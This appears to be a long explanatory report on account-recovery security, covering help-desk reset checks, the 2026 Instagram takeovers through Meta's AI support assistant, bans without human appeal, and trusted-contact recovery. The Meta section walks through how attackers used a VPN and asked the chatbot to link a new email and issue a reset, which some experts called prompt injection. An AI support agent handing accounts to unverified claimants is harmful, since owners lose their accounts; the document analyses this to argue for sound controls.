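### How websites handled a lost second factor in 2022

Consumer websites also let support staff remove safeguards, as Amft and colleagues found when they tested 71 sites. They first read the help pages of 1,303 sites that offered multi-factor authentication. The most common recovery methods listed were contacting support (38% of sites) and using backup codes (35%). A quarter of the sites gave no public recovery instructions.

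The practical test covered 28 highly ranked sites, 27 chosen at random, and 16 that looked interesting. The researchers opened free accounts in August and September 2022, so the results don't show what the same sites would do today. The sample left out sites that required a paid contract or identity papers at sign-up, which may have had stricter support.

Of the 37 sites that let the researchers back in, four did so immediately, without asking questions. Ten accepted knowledge about the account, such as when it was created or where the owner usually logged in. Of the sites that kept them out, ten refused to make exceptions for anyone without the original factor or the agreed recovery method.

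The researchers had saved backup codes for 39 of the accounts but acted as if they had lost the codes. They regained 22 of those accounts without using one. They told support only that their phone and wallet were gone, so most of the sites could have asked for a backup code first, but few did. Storing a backup code carefully adds little security if support staff will accept an email instead.

Two business sites required an account owner to approve the reset. But the researchers were the only users on those accounts, so they received and approved the requests themselves.

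Written policy did not reliably predict what staff would do. Nine sites restored access after explicitly warning that they wouldn't, and six accounts were lost without any such warning.

### Calling back and asking a manager

Facts about a person are weak evidence of identity because they leak and an impostor can learn them. In a call-back, the support agent hangs up and calls the employee on a number the company already has. An impostor who knows the employee's date of birth and manager's name still won't receive that call unless he has also stolen the phone or number.

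The agent must take the number from the company's records, and shouldn't use one that changed in the past few weeks. Otherwise an attacker could call once to change the number and again to reset the password, much as Honan's attackers called Amazon twice.

For most employees, a call-back takes a few minutes. But many people call the help desk because they have lost the phone it would call back, and impostors will claim the same. The company needs another check for these callers that is at least as hard to get past.

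The employee's manager can often confirm that a reset request is real. The agent calls the manager on a known number, and the manager speaks to the employee before approving the reset. Clorox's procedure involved the manager, but agents only had to know the manager's name and send an email afterwards. Asking the manager first would have given someone who knew the employee a chance to stop the reset.

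If the manager who must approve a reset is asleep, on a flight or in a meeting, the employee can't work until the manager responds. A named deputy shortens the delay. The approver must be someone other than the claimant, which the two business sites in the study failed to ensure. Managers can approve requests carelessly, just as Adam Griffin clicked "yes" on a recovery prompt, so speaking to the employee is a better check than clicking a button.

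### Holding resets of powerful accounts

A company can also delay a reset for a working day and alert the employee, the manager and the security team. The employee's existing login keeps working during the hold. If an impostor made the request, the employee is probably at work, using the account, and likely to see the alert that day, so the noticing rate r should be much higher than for a consumer's half-forgotten email account. The help desk can also check whether the supposedly locked-out employee is currently using the account. Such activity is a good reason to stop the reset, just as device activity is at Apple.

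A real employee also loses a day's work during the hold. The table below compares the hold with the other checks, using illustrative figures based on 10,000 help-desk resets a year, 200 of them for privileged accounts such as administrators' accounts. Each lost working hour costs $60, and a serious intrusion costs $100 million, close to MGM's estimate.

| Check | Average delay | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly risk of an intrusion needed to break even |
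|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back for everyone | 10 minutes | $100,000 | 0.1 percentage points |
| Manager approval for everyone | 1 hour | $600,000 | 0.6 percentage points |
| One-day hold for everyone | 8 hours | $4.8 million | 4.8 percentage points |
| One-day hold for privileged accounts | 8 hours | $96,000 | About 0.1 percentage points |

A one-day hold for everyone is hard to justify unless the company faces a very high risk. Limiting the hold to privileged accounts costs about as much as a call-back for everyone, and covers the accounts Okta said the attackers targeted. Manager approval is cheaper if the company uses it only for callers who can't answer a call-back.

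The table understates the harm of locking out an administrator during an emergency, because hundreds of people may be unable to work until that administrator fixes the problem. A colleague with a separate privileged account can often step in. The company can also restore the administrator's email after a call-back and return the special permissions a day later. This leaves some risk, because an attacker with an ordinary employee's account may be able to use it to get into a more powerful one.

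### Taking the override away from front-line staff

None of these checks helps if the agent who answers the phone can skip them. Apple's agent issued a temporary password after the caller had failed the security questions. If Clorox's allegations are true, Cognizant's agents could reset credentials without completing the required checks. A company can set up its software to let an agent open a reset request but block the reset until the call-back or approval is on record. Sounding upset or impatient then won't get a caller past the checks.

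Removing every override would lock some people out permanently, as could happen to Apple users under the company's old two-step verification. Employers have a better option because they know their staff in person. An employee who fails every remote check can bring an identity card to an office, and a small specialist team can approve the exception. If the employee works far from any office, a colleague or trusted local partner might check the card.

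If people work at night and at weekends, the specialist team has to be available then too, or an employee locked out on Friday evening may be unable to work all weekend. Attackers will also try to fool the specialists, so requiring two of them to approve each exception is safer, though slower. Automated support needs similar limits on what it can change, as the 2026 Instagram takeovers involving Meta's AI support assistant show.

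Companies can make test calls to find out whether staff follow the rules. Wired repeated the Amazon trick twice in minutes, and Amft and colleagues learned more from asking for resets than from reading help pages. A test caller should try the excuses that real attackers use, including a lost phone, an unreachable manager and a deadline in half an hour.

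## Meta's AI support assistant and the 2026 Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an automated help desk to reset the passwords. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the tool for account owners who were locked out. The tool sent the reset to whatever email address the claimant supplied, and the claimant could use it immediately.

### From the announcement to the attacks

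Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, published on 4 December 2025, said AI had made account recovery "faster and simpler". The claim covered several changes, including better recognition of familiar devices and locations and an optional selfie video to prove identity. Meta was still testing the AI support assistant on Facebook. It also said the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year. This was a relative increase, so the rate could have gone from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%.

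On 19 March 2026, Meta announced a wide release of its AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). The assistant typically replied in under five seconds and could reset passwords on Facebook. Meta planned to let it take similar actions on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada.

The abuse began around 17 April, according to a listing by Maine's attorney general, which Whittaker describes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). It may have started earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

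On 31 May, instructions spread across several Telegram channels. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker asked it to link a new email address to the account, and it sent a one-time code to that address. According to the Swedish report *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* (Dagens PS), pasting the code into the chat brought up a password reset button.

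The code proved only that the attacker could read their own inbox. Amazon made a similar mistake in 2012, when it accepted a card number that Mat Honan's hackers had added to his account themselves.

The VPN probably helped because Meta counts a familiar location as evidence of ownership. In its March announcement, Meta said one of its newer AI systems had prevented a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who seemed to be in the owner's home town would have hidden the change of location.

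The hackers' targets included the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They also took short or unusual usernames, which sell for high prices. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) names a developer who lost @albert.

Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May. The next day, its spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. On 5 June, Meta sent notices to state attorneys general, including Maine's.

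### A missing check or a tricked chatbot

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the version of the letter sent to Nebraska, calls the tool High Touch Support and says it "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the address supplied by the claimant matched the one on the account. Instead of rejecting the request as it should have, the system sent a reset link to the new address.

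Many press reports describe hackers tricking or persuading a chatbot. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, experts call the attack a form of prompt injection, in which text given to an AI system makes it follow the wrong person's instructions.

These accounts imply different fixes. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse, and the chatbot's wording or judgement made no difference. Having the software compare the two addresses would then fix the problem, because a claimant could no longer get a link by arguing with the assistant. But if the assistant was supposed to decide whose claims to accept, Meta would have to take that decision away from it, since better instructions might block one phrasing and miss another.

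The published attacks look more like the result of a missing check than of a clever deception, since the hackers could give a username and ask for a new email address without an elaborate story or hidden instructions. Stone told Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, that "back-end checks failed" and that the AI agent wasn't the cause.

The assistant is still relevant, because Meta had let a chatbot that anyone could talk to take an action that could hand over an account, without reliably confirming who was asking. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". His criticism is compatible with Meta's explanation, since the missing address check was one of those controls.

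Krebs on Security says the assistant added the new address to the account before the reset, while Meta's letter says only that the system sent a reset link to an address that didn't belong to the account. A waiting period for newly added addresses would stop the attack Krebs on Security describes, but could miss one in which the address was never added. It would be safer to send reset links only to addresses that have been on the account for a set time.

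Earlier attacks on companies showed that a human help desk can make the same error, but an automated one can repeat it much faster. If the abuse ran from 17 April to 31 May and affected about 20,000 accounts, it averaged roughly 460 accounts a day. There were probably far more attacks per day once the instructions had spread.

### How many accounts the hackers took

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the flaw had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Whittaker says Meta notified at least 20,225 people, but Meta's letter to Nebraska, dated the same day, says the company still intended to notify those affected. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) gives the planned date as 19 June. Some users had already received password-reset notifications, which may explain the difference.

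ClaimDepot also places all 20,225 people in the United States, but the state figures make that doubtful. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, but Meta counted only 67 people there, or 0.3% of the total. The hackers may have found fewer attractive targets in those states, or many of the victims may live abroad.

Isaac and Tan of The New York Times reported a larger number, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, the hackers breached 20,000 of these accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The larger total doesn't necessarily conflict with the one in Meta's Nebraska letter, which counted only accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, and an outsider had probably logged in. The other 14,000 accounts could be ones where the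 hackers reset the password but didn't get in.

Even the lower figure may include some owners who used the tool to get back into their own accounts. Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound for this reason. Evidently it couldn't always tell from its records which resets came from owners.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Meta says a hacker who had reset the password could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say the same. Hackers could request resets for accounts with this protection but couldn't take them over.

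Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that the attack did bypass two-factor authentication. Its main evidence was a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, that she had lost a second account with a four-letter username even though two-factor authentication was on.

Meta's explanation is more likely to be true for most of the accounts, because the company can see which accounts had the protection and which the hackers entered. But Meta also has a reason to describe the flaw as narrowly as possible, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of its logs. Wong's account could have been an exception, or hackers could have taken it another way.

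### Meta's remedies and what happened next

Meta says that on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled every unused reset link the tool had produced. It also put all potentially affected accounts behind a security check, so nobody could use them without proving their identity. This effectively froze the accounts, but for many owners the freeze came after hackers had already gained access.

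The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says more people reported losing access on 2 June, the day after Stone's statement. Telegram users claimed that Meta had only hidden the "Get Support" button and that they could still reach the assistant through scripts. Stone had warned that securing the accounts could produce reset notifications and extra security questions. Some of the new complaints may have had this harmless cause, but it wouldn't explain every report of a lost account.

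Wong told Reuters that she got back into her account in 5 to 10 minutes, but other victims couldn't recover theirs through the assistant, according to MacRumors. Victims also told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*).

Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. It kept using automated support. According to internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan, Meta decided to pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave every other product on.

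In September 2026, Meta still advertised help for logged-out users in some US and Canadian cases on its *Customer support* page, with more countries to follow, but didn't say there whether the Instagram tool had returned. Meta had also notified Vermont's attorney general. Press coverage doesn't appear to mention a lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the takeovers, though there may be one that attracted little attention.

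### What a three-day wait would have changed

If Instagram waited three days before letting a new email address reset a password, and alerted the old address in the meantime, anyone who could still read the old inbox could cancel the request. This is an inference, since Meta hasn't proposed or tested such a rule.

A working address check would have stopped the attacks without a waiting period. A waiting period would have been a backup while the check was broken, but only if it ran separately, because a bug in a shared code path could have skipped both. The part of the system that changes the password would have to enforce the wait itself, regardless of what the chatbot or the recovery tool had approved.

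The number of accounts saved would have depended on how many owners objected within three days. The table applies the earlier cost model's noticing rate, r, to all 20,225 people as if they behaved alike.

| Owners' behaviour | r per day | Takeovers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the alert | 0 | None |
| Owners respond as they did to the login warnings in the experiment by Markert and colleagues | 0.12 | About 6,100 |
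| Attentive owners | 0.5 | About 15,700 |
| Owners open Instagram once a day on average, and Instagram treats that as an objection | 1 | About 19,200 |

The wait would have been most useful to people like Wong, who noticed repeated reset attempts on her account, and to businesses whose staff check messages every day. The last row uses Apple's rule on device use, which suits Instagram unusually well because many people open the app daily but often go days without reading their email.

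The Obama White House account had been dormant since 2017, so even a three-week wait might not have protected it unless someone was still reading its email. An account like this needs a different safeguard, such as a rule that the support tool can't reset it without approval from a named person. This would be a small inconvenience to the owner, since someone who hasn't posted for nine years rarely needs access quickly.

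Even so, the wait might have saved the dormant account because other owners could have objected to requests on their own accounts. Reuters dates the high-profile takeovers to the weekend of 30 and 31 May. With a three-day wait, requests made that weekend would still have been pending when Meta found the flaw, and Meta could have cancelled them all. Complaints from more attentive owners might also have alerted the company in April, before most of the damage was done.

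This argument is weakest in assuming that Meta would have found the flaw just as soon. The company hasn't said how it discovered the attacks. If strange posts on famous accounts revealed them, the waiting period would have delayed those posts too, and discovery would have depended on whether anyone at Meta noticed a rise in cancelled requests.

### What the wait would have cost hacked owners

Most people who forget a password could still reset it through the address already on the account, without waiting. The delay would affect owners who need a new address because they have lost access to the old inbox or because a hijacker has replaced their address on the account. Meta built the tool partly to help these owners.

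A hijacker might steal a baker's password on Monday and replace her email address with his. If she asks for help on Tuesday and gives an address he doesn't know, she can't reset the password until Friday under the three-day rule. In the meantime, the hijacker can ask her customers for money or sell her username. He also receives the alert, because his address is now the "old" one, and he can cancel her request.

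Meta could avoid the last problem by sending alerts to every address the account had used in the past month and accepting cancellations only from the longer-established ones. It could also freeze the account while a claim was pending, but a rival could then silence the bakery for three days by filing a false claim.

At 20 dollars a day, the wait costs an honest owner 60 dollars. With r at 0.5 and a takeover costing 5,000 dollars, the wait saves about 3,900 dollars for each impostor's claim, so it pays for itself if impostors make more than about 1.5% of the claims that use a new address. If a hijacker is already defrauding the owner's customers, waiting might cost 200 dollars a day, and the break-even share rises to about 13%. Meta hasn't published the share of these claims that impostors make.

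The selfie video could shorten the wait for some owners of hacked accounts. If a person's face appears in years of posts from before the dispute, Meta could compare the video with those posts and return the account the same day. The baker might qualify if she often appears in her own photographs, but not if they show only bread.

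## Owners locked out with no human to appeal to

A waiting period, a recovery key or a help desk can return an account only if the platform hasn't disabled it for breaking the rules. If a hijacker broke the rules, the owner has to prove who they are and then persuade the platform to lift the ban, often without reaching a person who can look at the evidence.

### Failed recovery, hijacking and bans

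An owner can lose an account in three main ways. In a failed recovery, the owner can't pass the provider's checks, whether or not anyone else has accessed the account. In a hijacking, someone else gets in and changes the password or contact details. In a ban, the platform disables the account because it believes the owner broke its rules.

| Cause of the lockout | What the owner needs to show | Whether waiting can help |
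|---|---|---|
| Failed recovery | That the account is theirs | Yes, if the provider treats silence as evidence |
| Hijacking | That the account is theirs and not the hijacker's | Sometimes, but the hijacker may cancel the request |
| Ban | That they didn't break the rules, or that someone else did | No |

Some owners can't start recovery because they can't find a way to contact the company. This was one reason Amft and colleagues lost some of their test accounts. They sent each site a single request and no reminders, so a more persistent owner might have recovered a few of those accounts.

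*Achievement Unlocked* (2026), a study of hacked gaming accounts, reports that opening a support ticket on the games platform Steam typically requires access to the account, which the victim has lost. Some attackers deliberately moved stolen accounts to regions where the platform offered little support. In one case, the attacker kept using a subscription that the victim couldn't cancel while waiting for a reply.

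### How a hijacking led to a ban

Lauren Anderson, a professor in Denver, had posted on social media for nearly two decades, including about her recovery from a serious accident. She told Denver7, a local television station, that she woke one morning in 2026 to an email from Meta about a login to her Facebook account from New York. She had been asleep in Denver at the time. Within hours, Meta permanently disabled the account, telling her only that she had violated its "community standards".

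Anderson's husband found logins in the account's data from several unfamiliar internet addresses, which she says were in New York, Texas and London. The couple also found signs that someone had uploaded illegal images during what looked like an identity check. Meta may have started that check because the logins seemed suspicious, in which case a safeguard against hijackers gave the hijacker a way to get the owner banned.

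She appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal almost immediately. She says she never reached a human.

This is Anderson's version of events, and Meta didn't respond to Denver7's questions about it. But Meta's email shows that the company had noticed an unusual login before it imposed the ban, so it had some reason to doubt that Anderson had uploaded the images. If Meta had frozen the account when the New York login occurred, the hijacker could not have uploaded anything, and Anderson would have lost perhaps a day's use of it.

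Even with her password back, the owner would still have been banned. The hijacker had much less to lose, because a ban does not hurt him once he has finished with a stolen account.

### What owners lose

Anderson says social media brought her more than $5,000 a month at its peak and over six figures in total. The ban may be costing her less than that peak income now. She also lost touch with about 20,000 followers and doesn't expect to reach them again.

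Getting an account back doesn't undo the harm an accusation does to its owner's reputation. Amy Friend, who sells quilting patterns through Instagram, lost access to her account twice after Meta accused her of posting explicit or inappropriate material, according to Boston 25 News' *Back in Business*. She had to explain the accusation to nearly 30,000 followers, and some told her they had never seen her post anything wrong, as if she had posted it somewhere else.

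For other owners, the main loss is personal. *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of memories when Meta closed her Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to TechRadar's *It feels almost sick to me*, Meta closed her appeal within minutes, and she couldn't reach a human even after paying for faster support. Neither report mentions a hijacker.

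A slow appeal is especially dangerous if the platform deletes the data in the meantime. When Meta disabled the Instagram account of Cambree Buschmann, a Maryland high-school student, it told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't request another review. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* also covers another young woman, Sarah Jane Solomon, whose account Meta restored with the words "We got this wrong" after a television station intervened.

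Lockouts can also spread from one service to another. Meta disabled Buschmann's mother's linked accounts as well as her own. Someone who signs in to shops and apps with a Facebook account loses access to those too, and someone who loses an email account can no longer receive password-reset links from other services.

Support staff can't always repair the damage, even when they believe the owner. *Achievement Unlocked* notes that a gaming company may refuse to replace stolen virtual items because duplicates would lower their value. The study recorded anger or frustration 96 times and disappointment 43 times, and linked both to incidents that support had not fully resolved.

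### How many owners are at risk

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) studied how Google and Apple users had set up their accounts. It used account access graphs, which map the passwords, devices and other accounts that can open a given account. Many of the users would have lost access if they had lost a single device.

People can easily miss that all their recovery methods depend on one device. Suppose a phone receives the owner's login codes, stores their only passkey and is the only device signed in to their recovery inbox. Losing the phone removes all three ways back into the account, even though they appear separate in the owner's settings.

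The study measured exposure to lockout. Estimating how often lockouts happen would also require knowing how often people lose the device they depend on. To use invented numbers, if 30% of owners depended on one device and 5% of those owners lost it in a given year, 1.5% of all owners would face a lockout that year.

Petition and complaint counts show that lockouts affect more than a handful of people, but they don't show what share of owners are affected. More than 66,000 people have signed a petition for more human review, according to Denver7, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has confirmed an increase in lockout complaints. However, people can sign a petition without having lost an account, and press coverage can encourage more victims to complain.

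### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body the company set up, reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was the board's first decision on a permanently disabled account. It upheld the ban on an Instagram account that had more than 70,000 followers and had twice shown a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

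The Board nevertheless had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts. It received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, most of them from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Some said strangers had used their accounts before the ban. Others said Meta then disabled their new accounts too, because banned users may not open another one. The Board didn't investigate these cases, so the comments can't show how many bans were mistaken.

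In its decision, the Board says users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and should still be able to see the grounds for a ban and appeal it after losing access. It says that running a case through the same automated process again is not an effective appeal. It wants human review for borderline cases, especially when a single violation can end an account.

These principles would help someone like Anderson, who could explain in writing that she was asleep during the New York login. But they don't bind Meta. The case was a pilot without formal recommendations, and the Board has no authority to hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

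The Board also criticised the lack of intermediate penalties on Instagram, where Meta can stop a user from broadcasting live but doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking the rules. The Board suggested making an offender's account read-only for a set period. This would suit suspected hijackings even better, because it would stop the hijacker from posting and leave the owner's photographs in place.

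The journalist also struggled to reach a human, and Meta reviewed the threats against her only after she complained to employees she knew. Friend regained her Instagram account several weeks after she contacted Boston 25 News, which approached Meta on her behalf. She says a senator's office did too, and it isn't clear what led Meta to restore the account. An owner without such contacts may be unable to get anyone to review equally good evidence.

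### Canada's agreement with Meta

Canada's privacy commissioner began raising lockout complaints with Meta in February 2025. Meta introduced new recovery pages for hacked accounts and changed its appeals process, but the complaints kept increasing. On 28 April 2026, the commissioner opened an investigation into whether users could see the personal information Meta held about them, challenge its accuracy and learn how Meta used it when suspending accounts.

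Meta signed a compliance letter in late November, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published it on 3 December. CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reported that it followed 60 complaints from people who couldn't get into their accounts. Meta has six months from signing to fulfil its commitments, which include

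- continuing to improve the accuracy of its enforcement
- making the appeal process for disabled accounts and the recovery route for hacked ones easier to find
- giving the option to request a review more prominence in the notice of a ban, with less secondary information around it
- asking for only the necessary and appropriate personal information in an appeal
- reporting to the commissioner on its progress.

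Meta promised only "reasonable efforts" and admitted no wrongdoing, and the commissioner made no finding that it had broken the law. He has suspended the investigation and will drop it if Meta keeps its commitments. If he believes Meta has broken them, he must give the company written notice and 30 days to fix the problem before resuming the investigation.

Meta told the commissioner that it wrongly disables only a low proportion of accounts. Even a low proportion could leave many owners locked out. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, puts the number of accounts Meta disables at "billions every year" (McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*). An error rate of one in a thousand would mean a million mistakes for every billion accounts disabled.

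The proportion also depends on which accounts Meta counts. Many disabled accounts are probably fake. Suppose that, of a billion disabled accounts, 990 million are fake and 10 million belong to real people. A million mistakes would then be 0.1% of all disabled accounts but 10% of those belonging to real people. If Meta counts mistakes by the appeals it grants, it also misses every owner who couldn't appeal or whose appeal it wrongly rejected.

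Meta also told the commissioner that it gives every user in Canada the specific rule behind a ban and an explanation of how it made the decision, but Ault, who lives in Toronto, says she never learned which rule she had broken. One case can't show how often this happens, but the commissioner could check by asking Meta for a sample of its notices.

### Appeal rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a decision to remove content or suspend an account by complaining to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how the platform handles these complaints, and it may not decide them solely by automated means.

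Owners can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The owner pays little or nothing, and the platform covers the costs if the owner wins. But the platform doesn't have to follow the decision, so an owner can win and remain locked out. The owner can still go to court.

These rights apply when a platform restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. They do not cover a hijacker's password change or an ordinary failure to verify a claimant, because neither is a decision by the platform. An owner can therefore use the Act's appeal process if a hijacker posts illegal images and triggers a ban, but not if the hijacker quietly keeps the account.

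In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't explain their appeals or provide evidence. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission made Meta's proposed changes legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files. An owner in Anderson's position could attach the login alert, a list of recent logins and proof that she was somewhere else.

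Meta must also make its tool for reporting illegal content reachable within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. This could help friends of a hijacked account's owner report a scam, but it doesn't give the owner a new way to recover the account.

The Canadian agreement is the broadest of these responses because it covers both hacked and disabled accounts. Its definition of a disabled account includes one the user can't access because of login problems.

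| Response | Hacked but not banned | Banned after a hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board principles | Not covered | Covered, but not binding |
| Canadian compliance letter | Covered | Covered |
| EU complaints and outside disputes | Not covered | Covered |
| Meta's EU appeal commitments | Not covered | Covered |

### Why platforms limit human review

Human review is expensive at Meta's scale. If people appealed 1% of a billion bans a year and each appeal took a reviewer 15 minutes, the 10 million appeals would take 2.5 million hours, or the full-time work of about 1,560 people. Meta could hire that many, but they would need training in many languages, and some would have to look at disturbing material. The Board had separately recommended that someone other than the original reviewer handle each appeal. Meta replied that extending this to more of its processes could create "increased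 operational burden", according to Denver7.

Impostors would also appeal to human staff. In at least two cases in *Achievement Unlocked*, attackers contacted support staff posing as the victims and changed the account details. A banned scammer can claim that someone hacked his account, and a thief can use the same story to ask for an account he never owned. Human staff are not necessarily harder to fool than software. In 2012, Apple's support staff reset the password to Mat Honan's account for an attacker.

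A high volume of appeals is a good reason to sort them automatically, but a weaker reason to reject an appeal within minutes when the platform's records show a login from an unfamiliar place shortly before the offence.

### What a human reviewer can establish

When a user appeals a ban and reports that the account was hijacked, the reviewer has to decide whether the user owns the account and whether the owner posted the offending material. Good evidence of ownership may not show who made the post.

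| Evidence | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Government identity card | The claimant's name | Whether that person ran the account, especially under a business name or pseudonym |
| Selfie video | That the claimant resembles the person in old photographs | Who made the offending post |
| Login records | That someone used an unfamiliar device just before the offence | Whether the owner was using that device |
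| Earlier posts | That the offending post was out of character | Whether the owner's behaviour had changed |

Meta has told people who can't log in to Facebook to report a compromised account, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. It may then ask for an identity card, and it may ask Instagram users for a photo or video selfie. Meta may store the identity cards for up to a year to improve its detection of fakes, so owners asked for one must trust Meta with another sensitive document.

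Platforms should check login records first because they help show who posted the material and can be checked before a human gets involved. Suppose 1,000 banned people appeal, saying their accounts were hacked, and 300 are telling the truth. An unfamiliar login appears shortly before the offence in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the others, since some of those people were travelling or had bought a new phone. If the platform sent only the appeals with an unfamiliar login to human reviewers, they would have 340 to examine instead of 1,000, and 270 of those would come from people whose accounts were hacked. The other 30 people whose accounts were hacked would get no human review.

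Dishonest claimants would adapt. If they learned to create an unfamiliar login with a VPN or a borrowed phone before breaking the rules, the share of them with such a login might rise from 10% to 50%. Reviewers would then have 620 appeals, only 44% of them from hijacked owners, and would need to look for other signs of a hijacking, such as a new recovery address or a report the owner made before the ban.

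Some cases would remain unresolved even with a human reviewer. A relative using the family laptop leaves the same login records as the owner, and a hijacker who controls the owner's computer through malware may too. A reviewer can ask questions and notice contradictions, but can't see who was using the computer.

The platform could let a claimant who has proved ownership download old photographs and messages while the ban stays in place, even if it hasn't determined who posted the offending material. It would have to leave out anything a hijacker had added. Anderson was appalled to find that the data Facebook sent her included the illegal images.

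## Recovery through trusted contacts and wallet guardians

A friend can often recognise a locked-out owner by voice, which a support agent who has never met the owner can't do. Some platforms therefore let owners name people in advance who can help them back in. In some cryptocurrency wallets, these people are called guardians and can vote to replace the key that controls the money. An impostor then has to fool people who know the owner, though the owner must trust them not to take over the account themselves.

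### How trustees performed in 2009

*It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (Schechter, Egelman and Reeder, 2009) tested a recovery system for Microsoft accounts that used four trustees named by the owner. To reset a password, the owner phoned or visited the trustees to collect three codes. To get a code, each trustee had to open an emailed link, explain why she was requesting it and sign a promise that her answer was true. Once one trustee had a code, the system emailed the others and encouraged them to call the owner, who could log in and stop the recovery.

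The researchers invited 43 Hotmail users who had listed their trustees about four to six months earlier. Many ignored the invitation or never started, but 19 reached at least one trustee. Of those, 17 collected all three codes, 8 of them in under 100 minutes and most within two days. One of the remaining two had entered invalid email addresses for her trustees. The other had asked by text message, and two of her trustees refused, following the system's instructions, because texts are easy to forge.

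The owners' memory was a bigger problem. Of the 18 who collected at least two codes, 13 had to look up who their trustees were.

The researchers then tested two attacks. In the first, 15 participants opened new email accounts in their own names, as an impostor could, and wrote from them to ask their trustees for help. Of the 89 trustees in the final count, 4 sent a code or enough information to get one, 33 gave no known response, and 52 contacted the participant some other way. From these rates, Schechter and colleagues calculated a 0.019% chance that an attacker would collect three codes before anyone raised the alarm. They reported a 0.46% chance for two codes, although their formula gives 0.44%.

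So 58% of the trustees alerted the owner, while only 22% of the people in Markert and colleagues' experiment changed their password after a warning about their own account. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because phoning a friend about an odd email is easier than changing a password, but they suggest that a provider could stop more false claims by alerting the owner's friends as well as the owner.

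In the second attack, someone close to the owner telephoned the trustees. The callers were mostly spouses or friends of at least five years, and 19 of their 42 calls (45%) produced a code or the email needed to get one. Callers who knew the trustee succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 29% for those who didn't, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. If each call independently had a 45% chance of success, a caller who tried four trustees would get at least three codes about 24% of the time and at least two about 61% of the time, unless someone warned the owner.

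The researchers regarded these callers as close to a worst case. They also hadn't told the trustees in advance that anyone had chosen them, and thought that telling trustees beforehand might make them more careful.

### Contacts at Facebook, Apple and Google

Facebook introduced Trusted Contacts in 2013, according to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022). Users chose three to five friends who could send them codes to unlock the account. In 2022, Facebook told users it was removing the feature but didn't say why, so the removal isn't evidence that friends were letting in impostors. Perhaps too few people had set it up.

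KOB's *Facebook password security*, a local television report on the change, describes a woman who had changed her phone number and lost access to the Hotmail address she had used to join Facebook. Facebook sends its codes to the contact details on file, so she had little hope of resetting her password, though a code from a friend might have helped her.

An Apple account owner can name up to five recovery contacts. Each must be over 13, own a fairly recent Apple device and use two-factor authentication. When the owner asks for help, the contact generates a six-digit code on their own device, and the owner enters it to reset the password. Apple's *Get a recovery code for a friend or family member* tells contacts to give the code only to the owner directly and to refuse anyone who asks on the owner's behalf. Contacts who remembered this instruction would have stopped many of the callers in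 the 2009 experiment.

To protect users' privacy, Apple doesn't know who their recovery contacts are, so it can't remind users whom they chose. It advises them to remember the names themselves, but most of the successful participants in the 2009 study had failed to do so after a few months. Users who can't remember any of their contacts can still go through Apple's ordinary waiting period.

Google began offering recovery contacts in 2025. According to Google's *Recovery Contacts*, the owner gives a code to the contact, the reverse of Apple's process, and the contact confirms it through an email or notification. The contact has no secret to send to the wrong person, but an impostor who sounds like the owner can still read out a code and ask the contact to confirm it.

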